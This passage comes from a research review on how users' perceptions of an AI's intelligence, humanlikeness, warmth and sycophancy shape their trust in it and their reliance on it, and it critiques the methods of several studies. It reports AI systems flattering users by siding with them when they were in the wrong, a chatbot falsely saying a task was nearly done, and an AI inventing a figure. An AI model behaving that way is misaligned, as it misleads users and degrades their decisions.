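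The video's effect on agreement may have been too small to detect. In the first study, the video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. In the second, each additional point was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. If that link were entirely causal, half a point would raise agreement from 75.5% to about 77%. The experiment could easily have missed such a change, because each group's average agreement was uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The result suggests that a five-minute video changes beliefs about an AI's intelligence too little to affect reliance much, but it doesn't show that those beliefs have no effect.

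The effect of a video can also fade once people use the AI. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who rated cognitive capacities before working with Theta gave an average of 5.83, and people who rated them afterward gave 5.41. The tool group showed a similar drop. Theta was wrong half the time and often contradicted itself, so ratings might not have dropped with a better AI.

The machine video did change how people responded to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. They accepted consistent answers about as often as people overall (87% against 85%), so the video did not make them suspicious of everything. Perhaps knowing that a language model produces text one word at a time makes a contradiction look like a fault rather than a subtlety, but Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

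This extra caution could not improve decisions in the experiment, because Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. For example, one explanation gave the correct answer of 7 seconds but later gave around 30 seconds as the time food stays in the gullet. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong, so the same caution would probably help.

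Overall, participants got about 45% of the questions right, less than the 50% they would have scored by always copying Theta. They agreed with its wrong answers somewhat more often than with its right ones, probably because some of the right ones sounded unlikely. The researchers did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them Theta's, so participants may sometimes have agreed with Theta without relying on it.

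### Explanations that make an AI seem more intelligent

Designers can also change how intelligent an AI seems by changing the advice it gives. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people in Britain to describe their ideal partner for two tasks. In one, both players earned more if they trusted each other with money. In the other, they earned money by solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Participants divided 100 points among trustworthiness, competence, sociability and attractiveness, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their division.

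Some people saw only the AI's recommended division of points, and others also saw its reasons. The rest received a "knowledge nudge", which explained what mattered for the task and left them to divide the points themselves. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and the share of people the researchers counted as relying on the AI.

| | Recommendation | Recommendation with reasons | Knowledge nudge |
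|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intellectual ability | 5.19 | 5.61 | 5.84 |
| Perceived social ability | 4.38 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Stated trust | 4.81 | 5.23 | 5.68 |
| User's own sense of autonomy | 5.36 | 5.45 | 5.57 |
| Relied on the AI, money task | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Relied on the AI, puzzle task | 27% | 33% | 44% |

Reasons and nudges made the AI seem more intelligent and more socially skilled. They did not significantly affect how free people felt to make their own decision, perhaps because everyone could ignore the advice. The kind of support affected reliance only in the puzzle task, and in every group, most people did not rely on the AI.

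The increase on the puzzle task is hard to interpret because the researchers measured reliance in two ways. When the AI had given numbers, they calculated how close the person's final numbers were to the AI's. The nudge contained no numbers, so they checked whether the person had ranked the traits in the order it implied. The second test may be easier to pass, and some people who passed it might have chosen the same order without any advice.

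The researchers' statistical model supports the idea that richer explanations affect reliance partly through how intelligent the AI seems. In both tasks, people who thought the AI more intellectually able were more likely to rely on it. Those who thought it more socially able were less likely to, though this relation was statistically significant only on the money task. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues suggest that a socially skilled AI seems more like a person, which makes people less willing to defer to it.

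In simple correlations, perceived intellectual ability was only weakly related to reliance, at 0.10 on the money task and 0.13 on the puzzle task. The correlations for perceived social ability were 0.03 and 0.14, neither of them negative. The negative relation between perceived social ability and reliance appears only in comparisons between people who think the AI equally intelligent. There were few such comparisons, because people who rated the AI high on one ability usually rated it high on the other. This evidence is too weak to justify making an AI less sociable.

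Stated trust and perceived intelligence were so closely related (correlations of 0.93 and 0.94) that the researchers dropped trust from their main analysis. The questionnaire answers "I can rely on the AI" and "the AI is competent" may therefore express nearly the same opinion. Neither measure predicted behaviour well, and the correlation between trust and reliance was only about 0.1.

The paper also doesn't report whether people who followed the AI earned more with their partners, so it can't show whether making the AI seem more intelligent led to better choices.

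### Calling the machine "he" or "it"

People's beliefs about a machine's mind may also show in how they talk about it. Demir, Chiou and Cooke studied whether researchers can measure these beliefs from a team's conversation, which would avoid interrupting the team with questionnaires. They used a simulated aircraft flown by a synthetic pilot, software that works with two people in different roles.

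In a later experiment, 44 people worked in pairs with a synthetic pilot on a reconnaissance mission. The researchers counted how often people spoke of the pilot as a person and as an object. Speaking of it as a person was unrelated to how much they trusted it or how humanlike they rated it, but people who spoke of it more as an object tended to find it less trustworthy and less humanlike. Neither way of speaking was related to team performance.

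The researchers suggest that people speak of a machine as a person because it makes communication easier. Someone who says "he wants the next waypoint" may have no view on whether the machine wants anything. The two people in a team also became more alike in how often they spoke this way as they worked together, which suggests they picked up the habit from each other.

With only 22 teams, the experiment could reliably detect a relation with performance only if it was strong, with a correlation of nearly 0.6 or more. But the finding that personal language is a poor guide to people's opinions fits the five-week study by Nixon and colleagues, in which students used more teammate words for the agent they found less helpful. That difference remained when the researchers left out reflections that had prompted students to think of the agent as a teammate.

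### The user's own sense of agency

"Perceived agency" can also refer to what people using AI believe about themselves. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, use the term for people's sense that they can shape their own lives. A person can have this sense without believing that an AI can think and plan, and vice versa.

Between April and July 2025, the researchers studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot every day. Participants recorded video diaries about their use of AI and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Most felt that AI had made them more capable, and the researchers sorted these gains into five kinds:

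- instrumental: getting tasks done, such as fixing a door
- cognitive: thinking clearly and forming opinions
- affective: understanding and managing emotions
- relational: dealing with other people
- structural: finding a way through institutions, such as support services for a child with autism

People who reported such gains often kept using AI after serious errors. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it had failed to deliver. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. An AI gave a medical student investment advice based on an invented figure, and he laughed it off. He said that AI "isn't supposed to be reliable" and that he had never trusted it.

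Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories based on trust can't fully explain why people use chatbots. People seem to consider both how good the AI is and how using it makes them feel about themselves. Similarly, Pal and colleagues found in interviews that students' trust depended on how much a source knew, while their reliance depended more on how easy it was to approach.

However, the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots daily. Anyone who had given up on them after a bad mistake was unlikely to be in the sample, so the study can't show how often errors drive people away. People can also keep using a chatbot without accepting a particular answer. One salesman said he would risk an error if it was unlikely and would do little harm, which suggests he still considered accuracy when deciding what to do with an answer.

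People with unstable lives and little support used AI for more personal matters and reported the largest gains. One woman who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends called her chatbot her "big sister" and her nutritionist. A teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends saw AI strictly as a tool and used it mostly to save time at work. One man used AI often but felt no gain, because he already believed he was in control of his life.

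Doubting one's own ability seemed to encourage deference to the AI. One woman kept asking ChatGPT to revise her emails, then blamed herself for the wasted time. She believed whatever it wrote was much better than anything she could write. Her case suggests that reliance may depend on how intelligent people think the AI is compared with themselves. The experiments by Colombatto, Chen and Matej Hrkalovic measured only people's views of the AI.

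The interviews can't establish whether people's lives improved because of AI, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. Several participants feared they were losing skills, including a man who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Google, which makes one of the chatbots the participants used, funded the research and employs several of the researchers.

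## Humanlike and warm manner in the AI itself

Designers can make an AI seem more humanlike, for example by giving it a name, a friendly tone or a habit of asking follow-up questions. Companies have a reason to do this, since people may use a humanlike chatbot for longer, but critics worry that people will also trust it more than they should. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in it, but they were no more willing to take its advice.

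### What made a chatbot seem human

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming to be human or to have feelings.

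Afterwards, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as humanlike and 75% rated it as conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, they mostly described the conversation: how well it flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%), how fast it replied (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

The researchers conclude that people judge how humanlike a chatbot is by how it converses, not by whether it seems to have a mind. But the question asked for something specific about the system, which may have encouraged people to name things they could observe. A conversation that flows well may also be the reason someone thinks a chatbot is conscious. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and the two people whose labels served as the standard often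 disagreed with each other.

Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as more humanlike (an average of 3.98 out of 5) than those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). Some of this gap may come from differences in how people in each country use rating scales.

### More engagement, but no more money

In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined either a humanlike or a machinelike design with either a more or a less sociable manner. The humanlike versions had a human icon and a name such as Alex, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The machinelike versions had a robot icon and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The more sociable versions expressed warmth and empathy, asked social questions and adapted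 to the user's style, while the less sociable ones kept to facts and the task.

The humanlike design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, sociability alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. None of the versions significantly changed how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed. According to the paper's abstract, the rise in human-likeness occurred in every country, but in separate analyses of each country, the combined version had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

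People engaged more with the most humanlike version of the chatbot than with the least humanlike one, by 0.25 standard deviations. The paper's text reports this figure for the number of messages people sent, but the graph it cites shows the length of their messages. On either measure, people may have engaged more for reasons other than enjoyment. Social questions from a chatbot give people something to answer, and the humanlike versions also wrote more, which may have encouraged people to write more back.

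To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers used an investment game. Each person received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the AI decided how much to return. If a person sends *x* points and the AI returns a share *s* of the tripled sum, the person ends up with

100 − *x* + 3*sx*

Sending points therefore pays only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives.

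People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which test whether the data can rule out an effect of a chosen size in either direction. They could rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for every version. With about 600 people per version, the effect could still be as large as roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The humanlike versions also did not significantly raise stated trust across the whole sample.

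This is strong evidence about the game, but the game may not predict whether people would follow the chatbot's advice on something important. The researchers told players that the AI would try to maximise its own points. An AI that does this well returns nothing, so players who believed the instructions had good reason to keep the money, however pleasant the chat had been. The game also measures whether people expect the AI to be generous, whereas someone deciding whether to follow medical advice needs to know whether it is accurate. A few minutes of talk about food gives them little evidence of accuracy. As Lee and See point out, people can trust a system for one function and not another. The study also could not measure over-reliance, because the chatbot gave participants no advice to accept or reject.

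### Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the effects as "culturally contingent". In Brazil, humanlike versions made people more engaged, more willing to use the AI again, more inclined to see it as a friend and more trusting in the questionnaire. In Japan, the humanlike design without sociability made people less willing to use the AI again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting in the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

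These differences are best treated as ideas for further research, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not a small one. Comparing three humanlike versions with the basic one on six outcomes in six countries requires 108 tests, of which about five would be significant by chance alone. Finding a significant effect in one country but not in another also does not establish that the two countries differ.

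Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also conclude that humanlike features could improve users' experience in low-risk settings. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots.

### Warmth matters less than competence

The humanlike versions may have left trust unchanged because they did not make the chatbot seem more competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues propose that human-likeness raises trust only when people also see competence and shared goals, but their experiment did not vary either. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied competence, warmth and two kinds of empathy.

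Their 115 participants, with an average age of about 21, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the rest, they did the same with cognitive empathy (understanding someone's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges.

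| Raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no clear change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no clear change |

The chatbot's competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no clear effect on how human it seemed, while its warmth mostly affected how human it seemed. A chatbot can therefore seem much more human without people trusting it much more, or gain much more trust without seeming much more human.

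Warmth raised stated trust in Kadambi and colleagues' study, unlike in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues'. But nearly all of the increase (0.54 of 0.60 points) came between minimal and medium warmth, and going from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. People may trust a cold chatbot less than an ordinarily friendly one without trusting a very friendly one any more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' basic version was factual, but they note that GPT-4o has strong social skills by default, so that version may already have been friendly enough that adding warmth didn't raise trust. Kadambi and colleagues also showed each person every level of warmth, which makes differences in tone more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses one chatbot.

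The researchers did not find that warmth raised trust more when the chatbot was competent (interaction p = .90), so the results don't support the idea that warmth needs competence to work.

The effect of cognitive empathy on trust may be another effect of competence. Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised ratings of its competence by 0.80 points but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. An AI that understands what someone is asking will usually give a better answer, so the better answers may have raised trust more than the empathy did.

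Personal topics such as relationships made the chatbot seem more human than biology or history did, but did not significantly change trust. These findings all come from ratings, and participants never had to choose between their own answer and the chatbot's, so the experiment can't show whether warmth affected reliance or the quality of decisions.

### The same arguments in a warmer or more personal form

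Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured a decision as well as trust. In their fictional scenario, a city was planning a flood barrier, and experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. The 407 British participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After questioning an AI assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, the participants answered both questions again.

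Every assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added greetings, emojis and praise for the question. The tailored versions mentioned the person's work, studies or hobbies and used analogies from those areas to explain the arguments.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting, of all participants | Switched, of those who first approved |
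|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 40% | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 38% | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 41% | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 44% | 56% |

In each condition, 38% to 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. When the conditions were combined, 57% of initial approvers switched, whether the assistant was warm or neutral. The experiment could have missed a real difference of about ten percentage points, but there was no sign of one. Participants clearly noticed both the warmth and the tailoring, but neither significantly changed their trust in the assistant.

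The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each weakened this effect by nearly eight points, but combining them did not significantly weaken it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may look like attempts to persuade, or that analogies dilute the arguments. They also suggest that a personal reference clashes with a neutral tone but suits a warm one, though they tested none of these explanations. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on confidence when averaged over the other factor, so the pattern needs replication. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer.

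Confidence in the experts fell only modestly, but most participants who had first approved the budget later rejected it. This may be because the only options were to approve the budget "as is" or reject it, so someone who still respected the experts but wanted a slightly smaller budget had to reject it. The assistant also ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert. Their experiment can't show this, because the AI's objections always came last and no group heard them from a person. A second expert, or a printed list of the same arguments, might have changed as many minds. The changes in people's decisions do show that the arguments influenced them, since only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget later approved it. But the scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment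 can't show whether the arguments made decisions better or worse.

Trust and behaviour also diverged among people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms. They found the assistant less honest and unbiased, but were more likely to end up rejecting the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that they may have overrated their ability to judge its advice, or used it without thinking highly of it.

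Warmth may matter more when people are unsure of the answer. Yazan and colleagues cite their earlier study of information search, in which a warm tone nudged people towards accepting an AI's answers mainly when uncertainty was high. The flood decision had no personal consequences for participants, so being unsure may not have bothered them much.

### Agreeing with the user

Giving every assistant the same arguments isolates the effect of tone, but in real systems tone and content can change together. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (excessively agreeable or flattering).

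Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic AI affects users in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of the three experiments.

They first tested 11 language models from 2025 or earlier on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers in 51% of cases on average.

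In two experiments, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either defended or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows the differences between people who received agreement and those who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

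| Experiment | How far they felt in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of the reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the experiment that varied tone, the AI's conclusion about a person's behaviour mattered much more than how warmly it wrote. Half the replies were warm and personal, like a close friend's, and half were neutral and machinelike. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment could have missed an effect of tone about a fifth as large as the effect of the AI agreeing with the person, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of similar size.

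People also rated the agreeing model's replies as 9% to 15% better across the three experiments. In the experiment on tone and in the live chat, they reported 6% to 8% more trust in its ability and 6% to 9% more in its integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A friendlier tone may have changed some of these ratings slightly, but the evidence is unclear because the preprint and the published paper give the same estimate and interval for different outcomes, willingness to return in one and trust in the AI's integrity in the other.

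Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, so their results may reflect people's dislike of an AI that always calls their conduct unacceptable as much as their liking for a supportive one. Support also doesn't always win people over. In the five-week study by Nixon and colleagues, students found the supportive agent less helpful than the other agent.

The missing condition also makes it hard to say whether agreement made decisions worse. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit forum provided an outside verdict, and agreement moved people away from it. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been right, and the critical model faulted everyone, including people who had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions rather than apologies, although an exploratory analysis found that participants' messages to the other person more often contained an apology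 or an admission of fault after criticism (75%) than after agreement (50%).

The "dependence" in the paper's title similarly refers to what people intended to do. After a single session, they said they would come back, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

The experiment with labels shows that people can trust an adviser less and still be just as influenced by it. The researchers generated every reply with AI but told half the participants that a person had written it. Those who believed this rated the reply as better and trusted its author more, especially the author's integrity, which they rated 1.09 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7. Yet the label had no significant effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that advice comes from an AI may therefore lower their stated trust without protecting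 them from its influence.

People may also fail to notice that an AI is simply taking their side. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the agreeing model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. In the experiment with labels, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more affected by its agreement.
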